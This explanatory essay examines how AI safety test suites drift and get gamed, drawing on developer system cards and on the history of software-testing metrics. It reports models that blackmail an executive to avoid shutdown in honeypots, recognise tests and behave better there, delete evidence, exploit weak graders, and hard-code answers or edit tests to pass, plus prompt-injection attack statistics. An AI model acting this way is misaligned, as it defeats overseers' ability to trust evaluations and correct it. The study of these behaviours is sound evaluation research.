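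A narrow test does less harm if nobody can predict which part of the subject it will cover. One roof test examines only half the roof, yet it protects everyone in the car. The Texas exam covered much more of its subject, but teachers could predict the style of the questions, and much of the gain did not show up elsewhere. This agrees with Truong and colleagues' theoretical result that random, private tasks encourage developers to prepare broadly.

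Many safety tests do poorly by this standard. Developers can often raise a refusal score by training on prompts that resemble the test items, and if those items are short English questions, the training may do little for long conversations in other languages. Dangerous-capability tests are worse, because the easiest way to pass one is to test the model half-heartedly, and none of that gain carries over to safety.

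### A second measure for AI

A developer could measure how far its own gains carry over by copying much of NAEP's design. People with no stake in the release would write tasks from a broad description of the risk, without looking at the categories in the developer's test suite. Each model would get a random sample of these tasks, in varied formats and languages. The training team would never see the tasks or the model's answers.

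The developer would have to run both measures before and after the safety training, since a single score does not show a gain. It would also need a comparison group, like the rest of the country in the Texas study. A version of the same model that had skipped the targeted training would be a good one. Newer models may refuse more harmful requests because they understand them better, which would raise both scores even without that training.

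Just as Chicago's pupils tried harder on the exam that counted, an AI model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with an ordinary user. If it recognises both measures as tests, they will agree even though both are wrong. The second measure should therefore resemble ordinary use as closely as possible, perhaps by using real conversations. For dangerous capabilities, the second measure could be a repeat of the test by a separate team with more time and better tools, whose pay does not depend on the result.

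The developer would also have to keep the second measure from becoming a target. If executives begin to hold back models that do badly on it, the training team will soon want to know what is in it. NAEP has largely avoided this problem by not scoring individual schools. A company could similarly publish the average carry-over rate for its last several models without telling each team how its own model did. If that average were 40%, readers would count a 9-point improvement on the test suite as about 3.6 points. But a team whose fixes had not carried over would not learn this from the average in time to repair the model before launch.

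## Have AI safety test suites drifted?

Suite drift is a change over time in what a set of tests measures. It can make a new model look safer than its predecessor when it is not, or hide a real improvement. When a developer reports that its newest model did better on safety tests than the last one, most readers assume that both models were given the same tests and that a pass meant the same thing each time.

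Drift has four main causes. Developers may train a model on material that resembles the test, or they may test many versions of a model and release the one that scores best. They may also drop test items or change how they are scored. Finally, models may become so capable that nearly all of them get the same result. A target gives developers a reason to do the first three. But models outgrow tests with or without a target, so a test that has stopped being useful has not necessarily been gamed.

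A bare score doesn't show why it rose. If a refusal rate climbs from 95% to 99%, the developer may have trained the model on similar prompts, released a checkpoint that happened to score well, removed the hardest prompts from the test, or built a model that recognizes harmful requests better.

The public knows least about selection. In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it now ran more of its safety evaluations automatically throughout training, so that staff could step in before the final snapshot. This helps catch faults, but it also allows the kind of loop that nostalgebraist had criticised in the Claude 4 card. For dangerous abilities, Anthropic selects cautiously. Different snapshots of Claude Opus 4.5 did best in different fields, and Anthropic based its assessment on the highest score from any snapshot. Using the highest score on a refusal test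 would make the model look safer than it is.

### How Claude came to recognise its tests

The best-documented case of drift involves Anthropic's honeypots, tests that give a model an apparent chance to do something seriously wrong. In one, the model works as an assistant at a fictional company and learns that it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. Earlier Claude models and several rival models often chose blackmail. Anthropic then ran about 52,000 prompts of this kind on Sonnet 4.5, which acted deceptively twice.

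That result is less reassuring because Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. When Anthropic used another AI to improvise awkward situations, Sonnet 4.5 voiced this suspicion in about 13% of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found such remarks in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research found unambiguous remarks in 58% of its tests, up from 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo saw no strategic deception, but said it could not rule out that the model's awareness was part of the reason.

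Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely than earlier models to mention, without being asked, that it might be in a test. It was not necessarily better at spotting tests, because it did about as well as earlier models when the institute asked it to tell tests from real use.

Sonnet 4.5's training is a likely explanation. Anthropic had trained the model on prompts that resembled the honeypots, and the model's awareness grew during training. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic said only that it expected the behaviour to be related to safety training that now covered situations broadly similar to some of the tests. It described the overlap more plainly two months later, when it explained what it had changed for the next model.

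Anthropic also tested whether the awareness affected behaviour. Its researchers identified 14 patterns of activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent ideas such as "this is fictional" or "this is a test". They suppressed one pattern at a time while the model worked through the scenarios.

| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 normally mentioned testing | Normal misconduct | Misconduct with a pattern suppressed |
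|---|---|---|---|
| 100 varied honeypots | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9%, usually 0–5% |
| 50 prompts inviting sabotage of research | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent |
| Prompts inviting financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

In one honeypot scenario, the model had shared company secrets and could delete the evidence during a maintenance window. It normally refused, without mentioning a test, but it deleted the files when researchers suppressed the pattern associated with testing. Suppressing ten random patterns in the honeypots caused no misconduct, so the effect did not come simply from disturbing the model. This suggests that awareness of being tested can influence a model even when it doesn't mention the test, though Anthropic notes that the suppression may also have impaired the model's reasoning.

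These results allow a rough estimate of how much of the improvement was real. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same honeypots, so Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have improved by 11 percentage points. Suppressing the most effective pattern raised Sonnet 4.5's rate to about 9%, which left an improvement of only 2 points, less than a fifth of the apparent gain. But that was the worst of 14 results, and most of the other patterns left much more of the gain intact. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%, so about nine-tenths of the improvement remained even when Sonnet 4.5 was less aware of being tested. Anthropic reasonably concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the tests and partly on real progress.

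The model may not have been trying to fool anyone. Anthropic points out that noticing a test might remind a model of its principles. Even then, the test overstates how well the model would behave in a real situation without that reminder.

### What happened when Anthropic removed the prompts

For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic removed the training material that it suspected of making the problem worse. It trained the model on examples in which a user asks for help with a problem and unethical behaviour would be a convenient solution, and never on honeypot-like prompts. It also did not penalise the model for mentioning tests. Such a penalty could have taught the model to keep quiet about them.

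An early snapshot mentioned testing less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but the rate rose during training to a similar level. Anthropic suspects that it had encouraged the habit in another way, by teaching the model to think about why a user might have written a prompt, since one plausible reason is that the user is testing the model.

Awareness seemed to have less influence on what Opus 4.5 did. Suppressing it did not change misconduct on tests of research sabotage or of willingness to frame someone for a crime, and it raised blackmail only slightly. Misbehaviour increased modestly in the improvised scenarios, but suppressing random patterns had a similar, weaker effect. Anthropic warns that the comparison between the two models is only approximate, because it used different patterns and somewhat different tests for each.

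The change in training was also not a controlled experiment, because Opus 4.5 differed from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways. It supports only the limited conclusion that training on prompts that resembled the tests may have made the tests less trustworthy, but that removing those prompts was not enough to stop the model from recognising the tests. A developer could therefore keep every test item out of training and still be unable to trust the results.

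Anthropic stopped treating the honeypots as its main evidence about this kind of misconduct. It had already published less about them for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model released in October 2025. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Haiku showed awareness of being tested in all three families of scenario, and that the company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real emergencies. This was an honest reason for setting a test aside, but it interrupted a series of results that readers might have used to compare models. Publishing the Opus 4.5 results with a warning was better, because readers could see the score and the reason to doubt it.

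### Later Claude models

Awareness of being tested has remained common since then, though Anthropic's measures of it have changed. The May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports less spoken awareness than the peak seen in models such as Haiku 4.5, but more than in some other recent models. Suppressing the internal signs of awareness had only moderate effects on behaviour. A month later, Anthropic found significantly more spoken awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, again with modest effects. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

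The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses the model's internal activity to measure evaluation awareness. An AI investigator examines each test transcript together with readings from inside the model, and an AI judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness to a particular choice the model made. The share of transcripts at that level was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the source of these figures, cheema (2026) complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

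That omission is serious. If awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, it matters whether the model chose to refuse a crime or only to remark that the scenario looked artificial. The 43% also can't extend the earlier series, because the 13% for Sonnet 4.5 was based on what the model wrote, not on what investigators inferred from its internal activity.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some idea of the effect. It reports an outside experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. The task was a honeypot in which models often cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

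This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. A model might also read the added line as a hint to behave well, even if it would not have reached that conclusion by itself. The post also reports that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the environments of a benchmark designed to catch cheating, and that its average rate was about a third of Opus 5.5's. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, and it seemed to lie and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. If that holds up in larger studies, much of the improvement was confined to situations that looked like tests.

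### Learning to please the grader

A model may also learn to satisfy graders in general, not just to recognise a familiar test. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. Usually the same answer satisfies both the grader and the user, so a good answer doesn't show which of them the model has learned to satisfy.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which wish it followed. Versions from later in the run followed the grader's wish more often.

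The versions came from the same run, so training is a more likely cause of their differences than it would be for two separate products. However, the researchers had implanted the conflicting beliefs, and the run included no safety training to counteract this tendency. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen the tendency, but not that every released model has it.

Anthropic has seen hints of something similar in Opus 4.8, a model that did have safety training. It describes the model's growing tendency to speculate about graders as the most concerning trend of its training. The model sometimes reasoned about how its work would be scored even when the task hadn't mentioned scoring. Readings of its internal activity suggested that it also did this without saying so in a small but not negligible fraction of training episodes. Anthropic worries that such a model may prioritize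 appearing to succeed over succeeding. So far the trend has not come with worse behaviour, and Opus 4.8 misled users about its work less often than earlier models did.

Grader-pleasing would be harder to fix than ordinary teaching to the test. A model that has memorised a set of prompts will do worse on new ones, but one that has learned what a grader rewards can still do well on them, including any the developer has kept secret.

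### Tests that models have outgrown

The clearest example of tests ageing without being gamed comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which builds cyber ranges, or simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. By December two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). Both succeeded without help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded without help.

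The models had some advantages, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave them extra access at the start. But the institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. Both models did original security research to get through it, which they could not have done by memorising answers. Developers also have little reason to inflate their scores on a test where success means their product is dangerous and needs stronger protections.

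A range that both models beat every time can no longer show which of them is the better attacker. Measuring cost can keep such a test useful for a while. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, and a later model that beat the range for $20 would be more dangerous. Eventually, though, the institute will need a harder range.

Something similar has happened to tests of AI research ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to establish one by testing alone. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out its next level of concern. Anthropic therefore also asked 18 employees who used the model heavily whether it could fully replace an entry-level researcher, and none thought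 it could.

When a test stops being informative, even if no one has gamed it, outside evaluators have to rely more on judgement and on what the developer tells them. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten working days of access and ran only a few tests of its own. It took no payment for this work, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

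Refusal tests have also become less informative. Sonnet 4.5 gave a harmless response to 99.29% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 98.22% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic considered the test nearly saturated and put more effort into ambiguous requests and longer conversations. The old test still had some use, since the one-point gain meant that harmful responses had fallen by 60%, from 1.78% to 0.71%. This kind of test can also reveal regressions. A year later, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances.

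### Hiding the test items

The obvious defence against training on the test is to keep its prompts secret. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes practice prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark and hides the ones it uses for official grades. Developers can learn what kind of behaviour the benchmark covers without training a model on the exact prompts.

A correction to the Opus 4.5 card shows why a hidden set is useful. Anthropic had reported results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles, and said that it had trained only on the public training puzzles. It later explained that it had mixed those with the public test puzzles and trained on part of the mixture. It replaced a chart of scores on the public test with scores on a semi-private set, which it had not used in training. Without that second set, readers would have had no result on puzzles kept out of training. ARC-AGI-1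 tests ability, but the same mistake could occur with a safety test.

Keeping test items secret is less useful if they look like the public ones, as Texas schools found when new exam questions resembled the old. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognising an artificial scenario. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic makes the broader commitment that none of its alignment evaluations share tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training. This separation addresses the mistake it made with Sonnet 4.5. But Opus 4.5 wasn't trained on honeypot-like scenarios either, and it still often recognised the honeypots.

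### Using real conversations

If models behave differently because tests look artificial, evaluators can build tests from real use. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, on prompts that users had provided. OpenAI's production evaluations start from real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and have a new model write the next reply. These conversations contain the same kinds of spelling mistakes, half-explained problems and changes of subject that the model would encounter after release.

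Results from Opus 4.8 provide some evidence that this would help. When Anthropic asked the model to judge how realistic various transcripts were, it very consistently rated transcripts of real use inside the company as more realistic than transcripts of tests. The exception was a small group of tests set in sandboxes, closed-off computer systems in which a model can work safely. Most of the tests therefore still differed from real use in ways the model could detect.

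Even a partial improvement in realism can change a test's result. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic added a filter to its improvised test scenarios that rejected needlessly implausible messages from the AI running them. This reduced measured awareness of being tested by about a quarter and raised measured misbehaviour by about 5%. The increase in misbehaviour is small, which is fairly reassuring about that model, but an increase is what one would expect if the model behaved better when it suspected a test.

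However, few users give a model the chance to blackmail an executive or sabotage a rival's research, so a sample of real conversations could miss the behaviour that matters most. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also monitored about 10% of the model's actions while staff used it for programming, and found no increase in worrying behaviour. This is good evidence about how the model behaves in everyday programming, but much weaker evidence about how it would behave in rare, dangerous situations. Evaluators could insert a temptation into an otherwise real record of work, but the insertion may look suspicious.

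### Replacing tests

New test items can reveal weaknesses that old ones no longer detect. The best examples concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. Opus 4.8 had resisted almost every attack on Anthropic's old browser test. The company then hired professional attackers, who built 129 more complex environments that Anthropic kept out of training. At least one attack succeeded in 62.8% of them when the model reasoned before acting but had no extra safeguards. With safeguards, the figure was 3.9%.

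Anthropic found the same problem in programming. An automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan could not break Anthropic's latest models, so the two companies trained a stronger attacker. Given 200 attempts at each goal, it succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 57.5% of cases when the model reasoned first and had no extra safeguards. Testing with only the old attacker would have made the model seem almost immune. Anthropic warned against comparing these results with those in earlier cards because the attacker had changed.

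Replacement can also distort comparisons between models, because attacks tuned to one model's weaknesses tend to make that model look bad and its successor look like an improvement. The professionals developed their browser attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried those attacks on other models. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.7 in 78.3% of environments, a worse result than Opus 4.8's. But in a week-long contest where outside attackers worked on all the models directly, without knowing which was which, Opus 4.7 was more robust than Opus 4.8. The contest covered programming and other tools as well as browsers, so the results do not strictly contradict each other.

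Evaluators can avoid much of this bias by trying out new items on several models during development, or on none. They should also replace items on a fixed schedule. Anthropic has refreshed its browser test as models saturated it, which makes sense technically, but a developer that chooses when to replace a test can also retire one because it has begun to give awkward results. A schedule published in advance prevents this, though it will occasionally replace a test that still works.

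### What developers would have to publish

To detect drift, outsiders need first of all a history of the test suite: every item added, dropped or rescored, with the date and reason. The developer can describe secret items by category and number. When it changes the suite, it should also run the previous model on the new version. The reported change in score then splits into two parts:

change due to the model = new model on new suite − old model on new suite

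change due to the suite = old model on new suite − old model on old suite

Suppose last year's model passes 90% of the old suite and 97% of the revised one, while this year's model passes 95% of the revised one. The new model is 2 points worse when both are run on the revised suite. Comparing each model's score on its own year's suite would instead show a 5-point gain, because the suite has become 7 points easier. Anthropic already makes part of the same-suite comparison possible by running several older models on its new prompt-injection tests.

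Detecting training on lookalike material requires a different check, because the suite itself may not have changed. Outsiders could give last year's model and this year's model both the old items and a fresh set, as researchers did when they checked Texas's test scores against NAEP. If last year's model scores 92% on the old items and 90% on the fresh ones, the fresh items are slightly harder. If this year's model scores 99% and 90%, the gap has grown from 2 points to 9. The extra 7 points are probably specific to the old items, and the new model has not improved on the fresh ones. The comparison still fails if the model recognises both sets as tests.

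To expose selection, a developer would have to publish how many snapshots it tested, how each one scored and why it chose the one it released. Other developers could also adapt a check that Anthropic already runs on successive snapshots. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic looked for dangerous-capability tests on which a later snapshot did substantially worse than an earlier one, in case the model was hiding its abilities. A drop counted as substantial if the 30th percentile of the earlier snapshot's scores was above the 70th percentile of the later one's. Apart from two research tests that rewarded cheating, Anthropic found such drops only where the model had begun to refuse the tasks, and there it also tested versions without the safety training. The same comparison on refusal tests would identify sudden improvements that need explaining.

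Developers should also measure evaluation awareness the same way across several successive models, and report misbehaviour separately for transcripts with and without it. Any difference between the two groups would not be due to awareness alone, because the most artificial scenarios are often also the most extreme. Suppression experiments like those on Sonnet 4.5 help with this problem, and a developer that ran them for each major model would show whether its tests were becoming more or less trustworthy.

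Finally, an outside body could keep a small, sealed set of test items that never changes and run it once on each major release. The set would eventually stop being a useful test of newer models, but until then readers would have one series of scores that the developer could not revise. None of this requires a company to publish dangerous prompts or trade secrets about training. Most of what it would publish is counts, dates and scores that a careful evaluation team would already keep.

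## What happened when software testers were measured

Software companies have counted tests, failures and fixes for decades, and many have used the counts to decide when to release a product or whom to promote. Software testers, like safety evaluators, look for faults in a product that colleagues want to release, so the industry's experience is the closest record of how people in that position respond to targets.

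Much of the record comes from consultants. Hoffman (2000), in *The Darker Side of Metrics*, drew on more than 25 years in the field, but changed details to make the companies hard to identify and sometimes merged several cases into one. Kaner and Bond (2004), in *Software Engineering Metrics*, add incidents that Cem Kaner, a former test manager, saw at clients' offices. Companies usually call in consultants when they have problems, so these accounts show what people have done under pressure but not how often. The controlled studies mostly concern code coverage, the share of a program that its tests run.

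### Bugs reported

Testers are there to find bugs, so counting the bugs they find can seem a natural way to judge them. Microsoft's *Larry's rules of software engineering #2* describes a tendency among test leads to rate their staff by this count, and Kaner and Bond report that some companies base bonuses on it.

A tester can raise their bug count without improving the product by reporting trivial faults or several variations of the same fault. Tracking down a deep fault may take days, and helping a colleague produces no reports, so both tend to lower the count. Managers can also decide who looks good, since a tester assigned to badly written code will find more bugs than one assigned to reliable code. Programmers who know that testers need a high count may dismiss real reports as padding.

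Kaner gave two examples from his own experience in a column for Software Testing & Quality Engineering (1999). In the first, management was too eager to ship an unreliable product, so he assigned a talented tester to look only for faults serious enough to stop the release. That tester reported as few as four bugs a month, while the other eleven reported perhaps 25 to 150 each. The team delayed the release for six months by finding at least one release-stopping fault a week. In most weeks, that tester found one of these faults, often the only one.

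In the other example, two testers had found surprisingly few bugs in a risky part of a popular product. Kaner asked a more senior tester to check their work. After five weeks, the senior tester had found about five bugs and reported that the first two had done a good job. Partly because of this, the company shipped the product a day early and received few complaints. All three testers would have scored badly on bug count, but they had produced good evidence that the product worked. A safety evaluator produces the same kind of evidence when a careful search finds nothing.

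The count also leaves out bugs that testers prevent. AgileConnection's *It's Not About the Bugs* describes a project on which testers pointed out ambiguities in the specification and reviewed the programmers' code. The customer got good software, but management was fixated on the number of bugs found in the official test phase, when there were few left to find. On another project, the company rewarded testers for finding lots of bugs, and the work suffered badly from the late fixes.

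### Tests passed

The share of tests passed depends on what counts as one test, so testers can manipulate it too. Suppose a team has ten tests of 1,000 lines each, and one of them, or 10%, cannot run. Hoffman saw testers divide tests like these into sections of 50 lines and count each section as a test. The same 10,000 lines would then make 200 tests, of which perhaps three could not run. The share that could not run would fall from 10% to 1.5% without anyone repairing anything.

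Managers can also ignore tests the product is not ready for. In one of Hoffman's cases, senior managers released a product because all four tests that could run had passed. The other 5,768 could not run because the programmers had not finished the code.

Another company had decided not to fix certain known faults, and its programmers wanted the failing tests out of the statistics. Management would not let the testers reduce the number of tests they ran. The two sides compromised by rewriting the tests to expect the wrong answers, which Hoffman calls "institutionalizing a defect". If a program should return 105 but returns 100, the rewritten test expects 100, so it passes while the fault is there and fails if anyone fixes it.

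### Bugs open at release

Many companies release a product once the number of known, unfixed bugs is low enough. Kaner and Bond agree that this is one reasonable condition among several, but people can lower the number by changing the bug records instead of fixing the bugs.

At one company, staff closed 25 reports of unrelated bugs in the same part of a product as duplicates of one new report, which referred readers back to the original 25. Elsewhere, staff assigned a dozen old bugs to a developer called "Unassigned", which removed them from the count. One manager publicly criticised anyone with more than five bugs against their module, or section of the program. After that, the project, which had 40 modules, almost always had exactly 200 reported bugs and never had more.

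Programmers and testers kept the rest of the bugs on private lists, which Hoffman calls pocket lists. At one of Kaner's client sites, staff wrote bugs on Post-it notes and stuck them inside a cubicle until the official count was low enough to add more. This worked fairly well, but sometimes notes fell off at night and the janitor swept them away.

Stricter rules often just moved the problem. Hoffman describes managers who required staff to justify every postponed bug in person. Staff then began merging bugs as duplicates. When the managers reviewed duplicates, staff marked bugs as "no fix intended". When the managers reviewed every reclassification, new reports piled up in a category that was not yet counted.

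Some companies predict how many bugs testers should find each week and treat the product as ready when the number falls as expected. One such model had reported successes at Intel. Kaner and Bond object that the model rests on false assumptions, such as that programmers fix every bug instantly without creating new ones. They add that staff can make the bug counts match the prediction. Early in a project, testers can raise the count by running every test they have, even on features they know are broken. Later they can lower it by rerunning tests the program has already passed many times. Programmers and project managers have also slowed testers down by sending them on training courses or to the movies.

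Someone defended a model of this kind to Hoffman by saying that testers on an 18-month project had reported exactly the predicted number of bugs every week. Honest counts would not match the prediction every week, even if it were right on average. With ordinary random variation, a count that averages 25 a week will be exactly 25 in only about 8% of weeks.

Testers may stop finding new faults because few are left or because they have stopped looking. Kaner and Bond describe test managers who respond to a drop in new faults by trying new techniques, concentrating on neglected areas and bringing in people with other skills. If the count stays low after that, it is much better evidence that few faults remain. A safety team could respond the same way when its testers stop finding ways around a model's safeguards.

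### Measuring to learn and measuring to reward

Microsoft (2010) describes the bug count as a rough guide that depends on programmers promising not to manipulate it and managers promising in return not to misinterpret it. *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (Austin, 1996) explains why such bargains tend to fail.

Austin distinguishes between motivational and informational measurement. Managers use motivational measurement to make people work harder or differently, for example by tying a bonus to a score. They use informational measurement to learn how the work is going, so they can improve the process or send people and supplies where they are needed. Informational measurement works best when people behave as if nobody were measuring them.

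A manager who learns that a software project is three weeks late might use that information to decide whether to add programmers or who gets the largest raise. Staff cannot be sure how it will be used, and a promise not to use it for raises may not bind the next manager. Austin argues that without unusual trust, people will assume any available figure may affect their evaluation and prepare for that. The information then becomes less reliable even if no one uses it to judge them.

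Advocates of measurement often compare a manager to a pilot reading cockpit instruments. Austin replies that the comparison would be closer if gremlins worked the flaps and the fuel supply, and also controlled what the instruments showed because they feared the pilot might replace them.

Kaner and Bond also borrow the terms "distortion" and "dysfunction" from Austin. Distortion occurs when people have an incentive to spend their time improving the measurements instead of pursuing the organisation's real goals. Dysfunction is more serious, because people's behaviour changes so much that the organisation would have got more from them without measuring. If Kaner's best tester had chased easy bugs to earn a bonus, that would have been distortion, and it would probably have become dysfunction if the company had then shipped the unreliable product.

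Austin based his argument on published research, an economic model related to Holmstrom and Milgrom's, and interviews with eight experts on software measurement. He did not run an experiment on testers, so the book makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how large the effect usually is. Even some of the experts expected one system to both motivate staff and provide honest information. Another expert, Ed Tilford, says in the chapter *Purely Informational Measurement* that measurement would be tremendously successful if companies could separate it from motivation, but that he does not know how.

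Austin sees two ways to avoid dysfunction when a system is meant to do both. Either the measures must be perfect, which is rare, or the organisation needs a culture in which using the measures to judge people is unthinkable. Some other advocates of measurement advise companies to collect figures on individuals only for those individuals' benefit and otherwise to keep the figures private. Reporting only team totals does not fully solve the problem, because a team's total is also a score for its manager.

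### Code coverage and mutation testing

Programmers also measure tests by how much of the code the tests run. The following function determines whether a bank customer may withdraw money, and the test below it checks one case.

```
def can_withdraw(balance, amount):
    return amount <= balance

def test_withdraw():
    assert can_withdraw(100, 30) == True
```

The test runs all of the function's code, so coverage is 100%. But it would also pass if the function always returned True and let customers withdraw money they did not have. If the test called the function without checking the result, it would be useless, and coverage would still be 100%. Coverage is more informative when it is low, because a test cannot find a fault in code it never runs.

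Mutation testing is a more demanding check. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests catch a mutant if at least one of them fails. The test above catches a mutant that changes `<=` to `>=`, but it misses one that uses `<`, which would stop customers withdrawing their whole balance, and one that always returns True. Adding tests that try to withdraw 100 and 130 from the same account would catch both. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can catch them, and no tool can reliably identify them all.

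Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, used mutants to examine whether tests with higher coverage are better at finding faults. They built test suites for five open-source Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code, by randomly selecting from each program's existing tests. For each program they made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10 tests, and so on up to a maximum of 3,000 tests, for a total of 31,000 suites across the five programs.

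They compared coverage with fault detection using Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when the rankings match perfectly, around 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they tend to run in opposite directions. These are the results for the simplest kind of coverage, without adjusting for the number of tests.

| Program | τ, counting all mutants | τ, counting only mutants in code the suite ran |
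|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

In HSQLDB, suites with higher coverage caught more mutants overall but checked the code they ran less thoroughly. The number of tests might explain the other figures' apparent support for coverage, since larger suites have higher coverage and also catch more mutants. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlations always fell. They dropped to roughly zero for Joda Time, but for Apache POI they ranged from 0.46 to 0.85 when counting all mutants, which is still useful. The researchers concluded that programmers should use coverage to find untested code but not as a quality target. They learned little more from stricter kinds of coverage, even one very similar to what US aviation rules require for the most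 critical aircraft software.

*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference, found more support for coverage. It compared suites across many open-source projects rather than within one program. The share of statements run was the best predictor of how many mutants a suite caught, ahead of more complicated kinds of coverage.

A researcher from each side later helped write *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that comparing test suites of equal size is misleading. Programmers write tests for code that needs them, and the suite grows as a result, rather than aiming for a set number of tests. If a coverage target helps partly by leading people to write more tests, holding the number of tests constant hides that benefit.

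Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 231 real faults. For each fault, they built 100 suites with each of two methods, drawing on tests that developers had already written. One method added a test only if it increased coverage, and the other only if it caught another mutant. On average, both kinds of suite detected the faults more often than random suites of the same size. Choosing by coverage worked at least as well as choosing by mutants until there was no more coverage to gain. After that, choosing by mutants still added useful tests, and choosing by coverage first and then by mutants worked best overall.

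Coverage is worth aiming for up to a point, but a suite can reach that point and still miss many faults. Chen and colleagues cut suites down to the tests needed to maintain coverage, and the suites became substantially worse at detecting faults. Most suites lost little of that ability when the researchers kept enough tests to catch the same mutants.

Neither experiment shows what happens when a manager rewards coverage. The researchers chose from tests that developers had written during their normal work, most of which presumably checked something. A programmer with a quota can write tests that run the code and check nothing, which would weaken the relationship between coverage and fault detection. *Making Software Metrics Useful* (2026) compares the general problem to personality surveys, where psychologists combine the answers to many questions because no single one predicts behaviour well.

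Google uses coverage and mutants in a similar order to the one that worked best for Chen and colleagues, though it chose that order for practical reasons. During code review, its tool shows programmers individual mutants that their tests missed. Petrović and colleagues analysed almost 15 million of these mutants in *Does Mutation Testing Improve Testing Practices?* (2021). Programmers who used the tool wrote more tests, and over time their tests missed fewer mutants. For about 70% of the serious past bugs that the researchers examined, the tool would have shown a relevant gap in the tests when the faulty code was reviewed. In Austin's terms this is mainly informational measurement, because it gives programmers a specific gap to fix rather than a score to raise.

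Meta has used a language model to create mutants that imitate privacy faults, along with tests to catch them. Foster and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta's engineers accepted 73% of the tests in a trial but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. These figures don't measure how many real faults the tests prevented.

### Faster releases at Mozilla

In 2011 Mozilla began releasing a new version of Firefox every six weeks, whereas major versions had often taken about a year. This put testers under something like a throughput target. In a 2012 paper, *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, Khomh and colleagues compared versions from before and after the change. Under the new schedule, users did not encounter significantly more bugs after release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster. But when Firefox crashed, it tended to crash sooner after the user started it.

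Mäntylä and colleagues examined more than 300,000 mostly manual test runs performed on Firefox between 2006 and 2012. Testers had run the whole suite under the old schedule, but under the new one they concentrated on the riskiest features, which they could investigate more deeply. Mozilla also had to hire more contractors to keep up.

These studies suggest that faster releases do not have to make a product much worse, but they are before-and-after comparisons of a single product. Each rapid release also contained fewer changes, so less could go wrong. A new AI model may behave differently from its predecessor in almost any respect, so it is harder for evaluators to know which tests they can safely skip.

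### Coding agents that game their tests

AI systems that write software now do some of the same things as Hoffman's testers. An agent told to make the bank example pass could write a function that returns True whenever the amount is 30, or delete the check from the test. Anthropic reported both behaviours in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model sometimes returned the answers needed to pass particular tests instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes changed the tests.

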